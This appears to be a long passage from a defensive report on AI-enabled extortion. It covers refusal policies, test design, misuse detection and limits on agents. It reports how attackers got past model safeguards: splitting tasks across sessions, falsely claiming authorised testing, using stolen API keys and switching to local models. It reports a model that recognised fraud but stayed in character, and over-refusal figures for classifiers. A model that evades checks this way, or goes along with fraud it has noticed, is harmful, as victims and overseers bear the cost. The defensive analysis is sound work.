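Insurers should state in their policies whether related attacks count as one event or several. The attacker in the JADEPUFFER case came back through the same server within weeks, using a different program. If a policy counts those attacks as two events rather than one, the company gets a second limit but also pays a second retention. This question may arise more often if agents can repeat attacks with little effort.

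A policy could also restrict how the victim's side uses AI. It could reasonably forbid disclosing the policy limit to a model that sends messages itself, but it should still let a company use a confidential model to check a draft message before the insurer's negotiator arrives.

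## What a model should refuse and what it should still help with

Insurers can restrict how their customers use AI, but not what a model does for a criminal. That depends on the model's provider and on the deployer, the company that builds a product on the model. Both need a written refusal policy, because developers usually train a model to refuse using examples based on such a policy. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that gaps in these policies lead to inconsistent refusals.

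A refusal policy for extortion is hard to write because the criminal, the victim and the victim's negotiator can all paste the same ransom note into a model. A model that refused every request containing the word "ransom" would also turn away the victim and the negotiator, who need help.

### The rule

A model should not help anyone set, word, time or defend a demand backed by a threat of unlawful harm.

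A model should refuse to help set, word, time or defend an extortion demand. Setting a demand includes estimating the most a victim would pay, and wording it includes translating or polishing somebody else's draft. Timing it includes choosing deadlines and deciding when to publish, and defending it includes replying to a counter-offer or a plea of hardship. The model should refuse each of these even when it is the only thing requested, because an extortionist can ask for them one at a time.

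Publishing stolen data is plainly unlawful, but a threat can be unlawful even when the threatened act is legal. A person may be free to tell a newspaper about a manager's affair, yet demanding money to keep quiet about it is blackmail in many countries. The policy should count a threat as unlawful if the law forbids using it to get the money. A creditor may still threaten to sue, because suing is the lawful way to collect a debt.

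The model should still help with the following:

- **Reading a ransom note.** It can translate the note, explain the demand and the deadline, and suggest whom to call first.
- **Supporting response negotiators.** It can summarise the chat, work out what a series of offers reveals and check a draft reply. It can also predict the extortionist's next move, which means reasoning from the extortionist's side.
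- **Training exercises.** It can play an extortionist against an invented company, but not with a real company's confidential accounts.
- **Research on leaked chats.** It can translate, sort and count messages, including the threats.
- **Fiction.** A character can make a frightening ransom call. The story doesn't need a real firm's staff list.
- **Lawful hard bargaining.** A supplier can threaten to stop deliveries, and a solicitor's letter can threaten a lawsuit. A debt collector can press for payment, but one who threatens to shame the debtor in front of an employer often breaks the law.

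### What the providers' policies cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has applied since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Named, next to fraud and scams | Named only as sextortion of minors; otherwise falls under threats, intimidation and illicit activities | Not named; falls under intimidation and illegal activities |
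| Cybercrime | Ransomware, other malware and unauthorised access | Breaching other people's systems and malicious cyber activity | Malware, phishing and harm to other people's systems |
| Exceptions | Authorised security research and testing | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or substantial public benefit |

None of the three policies prohibits "blackmail" by name, but all clearly rule out writing a ransom demand. They give less guidance on requests with no visible threat, such as one to estimate how much cash a company could raise. Each policy would forbid that estimate if it served a crime, but none explains how to tell when it does. A deployer whose product reads company accounts should include that guidance in its own policy.

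The policies are also vague about lawful pressure. OpenAI prohibits "threats" without defining them, so a classifier (a program that sorts messages into harmful and harmless) that applied the word literally would flag a solicitor's threat to sue. Anthropic is clearer about debt collection and bans only the abusive kind. When the model prepares a legal document for an individual to sign, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review it and tell the individual that AI helped. A chatbot that contacts debtors would have to disclose that it is AI.

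No exception mentions ransomware victims or their negotiators. They don't strictly need an exception, since answering an extortionist isn't extortion, but a sentence permitting such replies would help whoever writes the training examples.

### Refusing only part of a request

A model doesn't have to choose between a full answer and a bare refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to pick one of three responses: answer directly, give only the safe part, or refuse and suggest something else. During training, they scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplied the scores:

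reward = helpfulness × safety

A full answer that seriously breaks the policy gets zero reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that includes a useful alternative might score 0.5, so the model learns to offer one.

On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT, GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) and by 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in training method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, against 87% for ordinary refusal training, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, the new method scored slightly worse in automatic grading on malicious requests about illicit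 activities, the category that would include extortion. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

Giving only general information can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20 models' answers to dual-use requests by type. An automatic grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers and 19% of those that first turned the request into a safer task. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given high-level answers to the riskiest requests. But the result makes sense for extortion, where general advice on how to price a threat is already useful to a criminal.

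If a request breaks the rule, the model should therefore leave out the general tips and offer to help with a different task, such as returning the data or finding a lawyer. Similarly, under OpenAI's approach, a model should refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if it could normally give the same information.

### Six requests

#### A ransom note for a clinic

If a user says they have copied a clinic's patient records and asks for a letter demanding $200,000, the model should refuse briefly, because the theft, the threat and the demand are all in the message.

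Mistakenly helping may do less damage here than it seems. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought that a model's help would barely raise the share of victims who pay, roughly 30%, because affiliates already have templates and payment depends mostly on the victim's circumstances. There is still no reason to help, since refusing has almost no effect on honest users. Yet in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), an open-weight model refused only 0% to 20% of requests to write a ransom note, depending on the kind of computer under attack.

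#### A victim who wants to understand the note

Suppose a user pastes in a ransom note from their company's server and asks what it means and how long they have. Because this user received the note, the model should explain it fully, warn them not to discuss their finances with the sender, and suggest contacting a lawyer, the insurer and the police.

The model should help a user understand a ransom note even if it has some doubt that the user is a victim, but it should not improve the note. A refusal would waste a victim's time while the countdown runs, and a criminal checking their own note would learn very little from an explanation of it.

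#### What a company can afford

A user uploads a company's accounts and asks how much cash the company could raise within a week. Lenders, suppliers and auditors routinely ask this. The model should decide whether to help based on where the documents came from and what the user will do with the answer. If the accounts are public and the user is setting a credit limit, the model should do the analysis. If the upload also includes an insurance policy and a list of copied folders, and the user asks what the company would pay to keep those folders private, the model should refuse. When the purpose is unclear, the model can explain the published figures and ask what decision the estimate is for.

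Failing to refuse is more serious here than with the ransom note, because the model supplies what the extortionist lacks. In the earlier example, knowing only whether a company's ceiling was high or low raised an extortionist's average income by about $50,000 per victim. Suppose that half the time a refusal just sends the criminal to another model, so refusing prevents $25,000 of harm on average. If a needless refusal costs an honest user $20 in lost time, the model should refuse once the chance of extortion exceeds about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250.

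If 1 in 10,000 people who ask this question are extortionists, the model should answer an ordinary request. The insurance policy and the list of folders could easily raise the chance of extortion 100-fold, to about 1%, which is well above the threshold for refusing. The real figures are unknown, but a model can reasonably refuse someone who is probably innocent when the possible harm is large.

#### A polite message with a threat behind it

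Suppose a user asks for a friendlier version of "We hope to settle this by Friday." The sentence could appear in an ordinary email about an invoice. But 20 messages earlier, the user described copying a company's customer database and said it would go online if the company didn't pay. Because of that earlier message, the model should decline to rewrite the sentence and explain why.

A model that looks only at the latest message will help the extortionist sound reasonable. Banning talk of settling by a date to prevent this would block many ordinary invoices. The model therefore has to take earlier threats into account, which is hard in a long chat if the software shortens older messages to save space. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) gives an example of a model that refused to explain how to blackmail someone, but offered general strategies after the researchers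 compressed its context. A deployer that shortens chats should keep a record of any threat and check that the model still refuses afterwards.

#### A negotiator who changes sides

A user says they represent a ransomware victim, and a model spends an hour helping them write replies to the extortionist. The user then pastes in the victim's latest offer and asks for an answer that will push it higher, so the model would now be writing the extortionist's reply.

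A negotiator who asks the model to switch to the extortionist's role could be practicing, so the model should find out whether the company and the figures are invented. If they are, it can play either side. If the case is real, it should refuse to write messages that the extortionist could send, but it can still tell the negotiator what kind of answer to expect.

An honest trainer who is refused needlessly can start again with an invented company and lose a few minutes. Failing to refuse when the model should could be far worse, because by then it may have seen the victim's limit and negotiating plan. Angelo Martino, the negotiator who secretly helped BlackCat, really did represent the victims, so proof of his job wouldn't have shown whether a model should help him.

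#### Payment for a security flaw

The most ambiguous request comes from a user who has found a flaw that exposes a company's customer records. They want the model to write an email that asks the company for $10,000 and mentions that they will publish the flaw in 90 days.

Many security researchers publish flaws after a delay, and some companies pay rewards for reports. The main test is whether the payment would buy the user's silence. If the user will publish on the same date regardless of payment, the model can help them report the flaw and ask whether the company offers a reward. If the user wants $10,000 to stay quiet, the model should refuse to write that demand and offer to draft a report without conditions. It also matters whether the user copied any records and whether the company invites such reports.

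If the model refuses everything, the company might never hear about the flaw, but writing the email as requested could help an extortionist pose as a consultant. One of the simulated examples that Anthropic published about GTG-2002 is a ransom note that offers a security assessment in return for payment.

### Claims of permission

A user's claim that a company has authorised them to test its security is weak evidence, because anybody can type it. The Aur0ra group falsely claimed that its work was permitted testing, which got a coding agent to help it break into companies, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*.

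Suppose 1% of the people asking for help with a security test are criminals, and that 60% of the honest users and 90% of the criminals say they have permission. Among those who say so, about 1.5% are criminals. That is close to the original 1%, so the claim should have little effect on the model's answer.

Older models seem to have refused requests more often when the user claimed to have permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50% of those that claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. Removing the claims lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the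 claims themselves probably caused some of the refusals, although some requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

Linder and colleagues show that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions with a different introduction. They recommend judging the technical content of a request and ignoring its stated purpose. They rate each request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how far it would help a defender, and how often honest users need it.

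That works well for code, but it isn't enough for extortion, because a credit analyst and an extortionist may need the same estimate. The policy should still consider the circumstances, but give more weight to evidence against the user's interest than to claims of permission. Criminals have good reason to make such claims, and honest users rarely have a reason to describe a theft they didn't commit, except in fiction and exercises.

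A provider can check a user's permission outside the chat. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work, and a deployer that serves incident response firms could verify each firm before opening an account. But permission to test a network doesn't cover extorting its owner. Even a verified tester who wants to rehearse a ransom demand can use invented figures.

### Testing the policy

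A developer needs to count both missed refusals, where the model gives help that the rule forbids, and over-refusals, where the model refuses a legitimate request because the request resembles a harmful one. If the developer counted only missed refusals, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

The most informative tests use pairs of requests that differ only in the deciding fact:

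| The same in both | Harmful version | Legitimate version |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and a question about available cash | The user has listed stolen folders | The user is setting a credit limit |
| A request to settle by Friday | An earlier message threatened a leak | An earlier message discussed an unpaid invoice |
| A reply to a $60,000 offer | The company is real | The company is invented |
| A report of a security flaw | Payment buys silence | Payment changes nothing |

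The harmful and harmless versions of a test request should be equally long and polite, because otherwise a model could pass by reacting to style. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies the same principle to agents. It keeps the tools, the situation and the possible actions the same, and changes only the facts that decide whether an action is allowed.

The developer should also count how often a model handles both versions in a pair correctly. A model that handles 90% of the harmful versions and 90% of the legitimate ones correctly could get both right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of pairs. At 80%, it either helped with both versions or refused both in one of every five pairs.

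#### Wording and ambiguous cases

Developers need to test each request in several wordings, because testing only one can't show whether the safety of a model's answer depends on the phrasing. OpenSafeIntent contains 115 tasks, each in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, with four paraphrases of the dual-use one. Averaged across models, all five wordings of the dual-use request got safe answers in 53% of cases, all five got unsafe answers in 21%, and the result depended on the wording in 25%.

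When a model gave an unsafe answer, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the request again and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models still chose an unrestricted answer, so they hadn't recognised the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal. A clearer description of extortion might help models that miss the risk, but would probably do little for those that recognise it but still answer unsafely.

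Automatic graders are least reliable on the ambiguous requests. On the dual-use prompts, the grader's harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while people differed from each other by 0.56. People should therefore grade at least a sample of these cases. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, reduces the need for judgement in separating justified refusals from over-refusals by checking fixed rules and permissions first. A model judges only the refusals that those checks can't settle, though a model also judges whether the agent did anything unsafe.

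#### Many turns and tools

OpenSafeIntent uses single messages, so it can't test a polite message that follows an earlier threat, or a negotiator who changes sides. To test these cases, a developer should place the threat or the change of role at different points in a long chat, then repeat the test after the software has shortened the chat. The legitimate chats in the test should be the same length and contain the same number of alarming words.

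Tests that give a model tools need fake ones, such as a file server with invented accounts and an email program that sends nothing. AgentHarm, a benchmark with 110 basic tasks, uses 104 such tools and covers 11 kinds of harm, including fraud and cybercrime. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when nobody tried to bypass the model's safeguards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the test method is still useful.

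Developers can also build on existing matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 316 such pairs, including 101 from AgentHarm. The 150 pairs about household tasks aren't relevant to extortion, so developers would still have to write ransom cases.

If an agent reads the stolen accounts and calculates the most the company could pay before declining to send the email, the extortionist already has the figure, and the test should count that as a missed refusal. Over-refusals can also be hard to notice. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent may fail silently after a refusal, where a person would have rephrased the request, so the test should check whether the agent finished the legitimate task.

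#### The model and the product around it

Developers should test the complete product, because classifiers can block requests that the model would have answered. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy. But according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, one group of outside testers reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and another on about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark for agents. In that benchmark, the system switched to an older model partway through a task and recorded the change only in a separate log.

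Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its classifiers would still block some as a precaution. A response firm that plans to use such a model should test it on old cases before a live one.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counts only missed refusals, not wrongful refusals of legitimate requests, and it doesn't cover ransom demands separately. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An incident-response negotiator might be flagged because their account is full of threats and Bitcoin addresses, so tests of legitimate requests should include accounts with that kind of history.

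Finally, a small test can't show that a serious error is rare. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 independent harmful requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent requests without a mistake. Five paraphrases of one request don't count as five independent requests.

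## How providers detect extortion and limit agents

An extortionist who can't get a model to write a ransom demand may still get most of the work done by splitting it across conversations. They might ask for a summary of a company's accounts in one, a translation of a business letter in another, and a polite reply to someone who has missed a deadline in a third. These requests look like ordinary accounting, translation and customer service, so a model that follows its refusal policy perfectly could help with all of them.

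Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives examples that do not involve extortion. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building surveillance tools, but the safeguards were less effective once the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions. A Russian buyer of military goods mostly asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane.

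The closest case to an automated ransom chat is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese company. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users. The apps advertised these matches as human and charged users for messages. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

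### Checking messages and sessions

The fastest check is a classifier that scores each request, and often the reply, before the user receives anything. Anthropic's most capable models now have classifiers that immediately block requests for ransomware or mass data theft, as Guru, Moix and Klein report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The company also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. These checks can stop a plain ransom demand but are much less effective against a polite sentence about settling by Friday.

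Victims also paste in the messages criminals write. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If that is right, a classifier that flagged every scam message would mostly flag people trying to protect themselves.

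A check on the whole session can connect a polite sentence with an earlier threat and take earlier refusals into account. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for malware one step at a time after it had blocked their direct requests. But honest users also rephrase requests after a refusal, so rephrasing is a weak signal unless the requests together add up to something harmful. A session check also misses anything the user does in another session, on another account or with another company's model.

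### The arithmetic of false alarms

Extortion is so rare among a provider's conversations that even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations involve extortion, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 cases of extortion and about 10,000 other conversations.

A second check, using the full session and the account's history, might keep 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. Human investigators might then confirm 90% of the true cases they review and clear 95% of the false ones:

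| After | Extortion cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Human review | 77 | 5 | 94% |

If each review takes half an hour, the second check cuts the investigators' work from about 5,000 hours to 93. If the provider skipped the investigators and banned every account that failed both automatic checks, more than half of the bans would be wrong. But the full process misses 23 of the 100 extortionists, up from 5 with the first classifier alone.

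The second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, as with a second test for an automated counterpart. If it kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, investigators would have 2,000 innocent conversations to review. The result also depends on how common extortion is, which no provider knows. With 10 cases in 10 million conversations instead of 100, only about 8% of the conversations still flagged after the second check would involve extortion.

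### Linking accounts

Criminals spread their work over many accounts, partly so that one ban disrupts little of it. Google describes software that registers accounts automatically, and relay services that pool accounts from several AI companies and hide who sent each request. Providers can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address, and Google recommends that they learn to recognise the network infrastructure behind the relays.

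Suppose an extortionist makes 20 requests, each with a 5% chance of being flagged as suspicious, and the provider investigates any account with at least two flags. If all the requests come from one account, the chance of an investigation is 26%. If the extortionist splits them equally among four accounts, the chance that at least one is investigated falls to 9%. If the provider links the four accounts and counts their flags together, the chance returns to 26%.

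If each request from an honest user has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the user has only about a 0.02% chance of reaching two flags in 20 requests. A negotiator at a response firm might reach two in a single morning, because every message concerns a ransom. The provider therefore needs to know which accounts belong to response firms before it counts flags.

Links between accounts can also mislead, because people at one university or company share network addresses, as do strangers who use the same VPN. In one weapons case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An investigator who looked at those eight separately would have cleared them, but a mistaken link could get eight innocent people banned.

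Stolen API keys make detection harder still. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's history and payment details belonged to an honest customer, so a search for linked accounts would have pointed to a victim. A sudden change in use is a better clue, such as when a key that a retailer normally uses to write product descriptions is used to analyse another company's bank statements.

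### Investigations, bans and warnings

Human investigators can read flagged conversations together, look up the companies named in them and check whether anyone has reported a theft. They often need outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company investigated a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent people, translate messages to their targets and do routine office work. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical clues to other companies and the authorities, but could not verify how much money the victims had lost.

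After GTG-2002, the data extortion operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for that kind of activity. It also added another detection method to its routine checks and shared technical indicators with partners. Indicators are clues, such as network addresses and domain names, that help others recognise the same criminals.

These measures didn't end extortion by Claude users. Anthropic says the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, then posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the company to pay. A separate Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. Agents did much of the hacking in these operations, but people chose the targets and decided how to make money from the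 data. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude negotiating payments.

Google also uses classifiers and protections inside its Gemini models, and says it disables malicious accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that Google shuts down the associated cloud projects as well, but expects attackers to adapt and carry on.

A ban may not keep an operator out for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Rival providers can prevent some of these workarounds by sharing indicators, but criminals can replace a network address quickly, so providers need to share indicators while they are still in use.

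The most valuable result of an investigation may be a warning to the victim. If a provider sees a user sorting a company's stolen files, it could alert the company before any ransom note arrives, giving the company time to shut the intruder out and prepare to negotiate. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic worked with victims as well as the authorities.

Response firms could also help providers, which can't see the ransom chat. If a negotiator sent the provider a distinctive sentence from the extortionist, the provider could search its records for an exact match. A match would connect an account to a crime with little risk of error. If the search found nothing, the provider would learn very little, because the criminal might have edited the sentence, used another company's model or written it without help.

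### What the published figures leave out

The broadest figures on misuse come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Because they added these scores rather than multiplying them, an account that built working malware still ranks as risky even if nobody has found a victim.

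Two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, but these had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The highest-scoring user, a spy operation, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but had an agent carry them out in sequence with little human help. Providers should therefore look at how requests fit together rather than count suspicious ones.

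The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably overrepresents heavier users, and they couldn't include accounts that Anthropic never caught. The study provides little evidence about ransom negotiations because ATT&CK mostly describes break-ins.

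Providers choose what to disclose. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. A company benefits from showing that it catches criminals, but has much less reason to publish how many it missed or how many innocent customers it banned. More useful reports would give the number of extortion cases, the average time from first misuse to ban, the share found through outside tips, and the number of bans reversed on appeal. An independent auditor could check a sample.

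### Privacy and wrongful bans

A provider has to keep conversations for a while and let some staff read them to check sessions and link accounts. A lawyer's conversations may be legally privileged, and a response negotiator's may contain a victim's offers and strategy. Angelo Martino sold BlackCat this kind of information, and a corrupt employee at a provider could do the same.

Some business customers therefore have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. Criminals can benefit from those agreements too. The virus researchers' platform used such a service, which hid the content of its requests from Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its riskiest biological capabilities requires verifying users' identities and storing at least some data.

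For extortion, a reasonable compromise is to run the classifier on every conversation as it happens but store only the flagged ones. The provider would keep these for investigators for a fixed period and record every employee who opens them. Verified response firms could keep their own logs instead. Storing only flagged conversations would make it harder to detect extortion that a user had split into harmless-looking pieces, because the provider would already have deleted most of them.

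A wrongful ban could seriously harm a small company by cutting it off in the middle of a ransom negotiation. When the evidence is unclear, the provider should block only the doubtful reply and keep the account open while a person reviews the case. If someone appeals and says they are under attack, the provider should answer within hours. If the misuse came through a stolen key, the provider should cancel the key and contact its owner, who may not know about the break-in.

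A correctly banned account may belong to someone who is being coerced. OpenAI found signs that some people in the Cambodian network were trafficking victims forced to work as scammers. A provider that reports such accounts to the police should include those signs.

### Limits on agents

An agent can do more harm than a chatbot because it can send messages, move money and copy files. Several parties could limit what it does:

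| Limit | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for high-risk tools | Provider or deployer, or a law | Criminals can steal verified accounts |
| Caps and approvals for bulk messages | Deployer, or the email or messaging service | A ransom chat needs few messages |
| Approval for payments | Deployer or bank | Extortionists collect ransoms elsewhere |
| Logs of what the agent did | Provider's contract with the deployer, or a law | A criminal deployer can falsify them |
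| Restrictions on access keys | Key's owner, with safe defaults from the provider | An intruder may control the owner's servers |

Identity checks make sense for tools that scan other people's networks, publish large collections of files or contact strangers in bulk, but would be excessive for someone asking what a ransom note means. Criminals can also get past them. According to Anthropic, the criminal who sought up to $2.5 million built bots that passed automated identity checks on financial and shopping sites, and stored the verified accounts for later. The criminal also tricked people into completing real identity checks through a fake site, then took over their sessions. Providers and deployers should repeat a check when an account's behaviour changes sharply, rather than rely on one from months earlier.

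A cap on bulk messages would help against mass extortion of small firms and against groups that contact a victim's employees and customers, but it would do little against a single ransom negotiation. A deployer might require a person to approve any message from an agent to more than 20 new recipients. The approver should see the text and the list of recipients, since people would soon click a bare "continue" button out of habit.

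Payment approvals mainly protect the victim. If a company uses an agent to help negotiate, that agent should have no way to send a ransom, even if the extortionist's message leads it to treat the deal as done. Two people should approve the payment in a system the agent can't access.

A deployer's log should record who gave the agent its instructions, which tools it used, what it sent and who approved it. Ninety days would be a sensible minimum for keeping the log, with an automatic hold on deletion once anyone reports a crime. In the dating-app case the deployer was running the fraud, so the provider can't depend only on the deployer's records. It should also sample conversations from products that message large numbers of people, and compare them with what the deployer tells users.

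Companies that use AI also need to protect their AI keys. FulcrumSec claimed it charged its analysis of a victim's data to the victim's own key. Anthropic says a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it without paying, and hide behind its owner. Criminals can also get keys by attacking shared software. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many AI models, and the attack may have exposed many AI keys. Google says the group made money from stolen credentials by working with ransomware and data extortion groups.

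A spending cap won't prevent this kind of misuse. Having a model read 10,000 pages of stolen documents would cost $21, at 700 tokens a page and $3 per million tokens, and any cap high enough for normal business would allow that. A company should instead give each product its own key, restrict the key to that product's servers, and set an alert for unusual use. It should also keep keys out of its code, where intruders routinely search for them, and replace every key after a break-in.

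### Criminals can run their own models

These measures work only if a provider or deployer can see what the model is doing and stop it. A criminal who runs an open-weight model privately needs no account, and no company can check the messages or ban the user. If criminals can easily switch to such models, strict safeguards may mostly burden honest customers.

Attackers were running their own models in 2026. In November, Google reported what it believes was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones. The system analyzed security updates to common software to find the flaws they fixed, then attacked websites that hadn't installed them. Anthropic describes a surveillance platform in Mali that was designed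 with Claude but ran on local models, so banning its builder had no effect on the finished platform. Neither case involved a ransom negotiation.

A negotiation may be easier than a break-in to move to a private model. It involves short messages, and the open-weight model in *Ransomware 3.0* seldom refused to write ransom notes. A capable open-weight model can surely also find an insurance limit in a stolen folder. The gap between private and commercial models may shrink further, because some AI companies train on the output of better models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train its Qwen models, many of which anyone can download. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

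Criminals still go to some trouble to use commercial models. Prices for stolen AI accounts on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Prices may have risen because bans reduced supply or because demand grew, but few people would pay them if a free model worked as well. Even the automated attack that Google found used commercial models for some tasks.

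Higher costs alone won't deter extortionists. In the earlier example, a chatbot that cost $50 per victim made an expected profit of $1,550 from a 20% chance of an $8,000 payment. If bans doubled the cost to $100, the expected profit would still be $1,500. Forcing the criminal to use a worse model could matter more. If that cut the chance of payment to 15%, the expected profit would fall to $1,150 at the original cost. But a worse model might persuade just as many victims, since payment depends mostly on their circumstances.

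Refusal probably matters more during the theft, when an agent has to complete many steps in an unfamiliar network. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models, gave up on Claude Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and a rival's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Strict safeguards can therefore deter misuse of a provider's own model, but they help less if another equally capable model is easier to misuse.

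How much a delay helps depends on when it happens. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A classifier that blocks an agent during those hours might prevent much of the theft, while a ban two weeks later might not prevent any of it. Once the ransom talks have begun, a criminal who loses access to a model can write the next message without it.

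Criminals who use a commercial model also leave evidence with its provider. An account has payment details, network addresses and perhaps a record of the stolen files, whereas a private model leaves its record on the criminal's own machine. This gives the provider some reason to watch an extortionist quietly instead of driving them to a private model, but it can't justify helping with the crime in the meantime. The provider should block the harmful replies immediately, preserve the record and warn the victim. It can delay the ban for a day or two if the police think the next login might identify the criminal.
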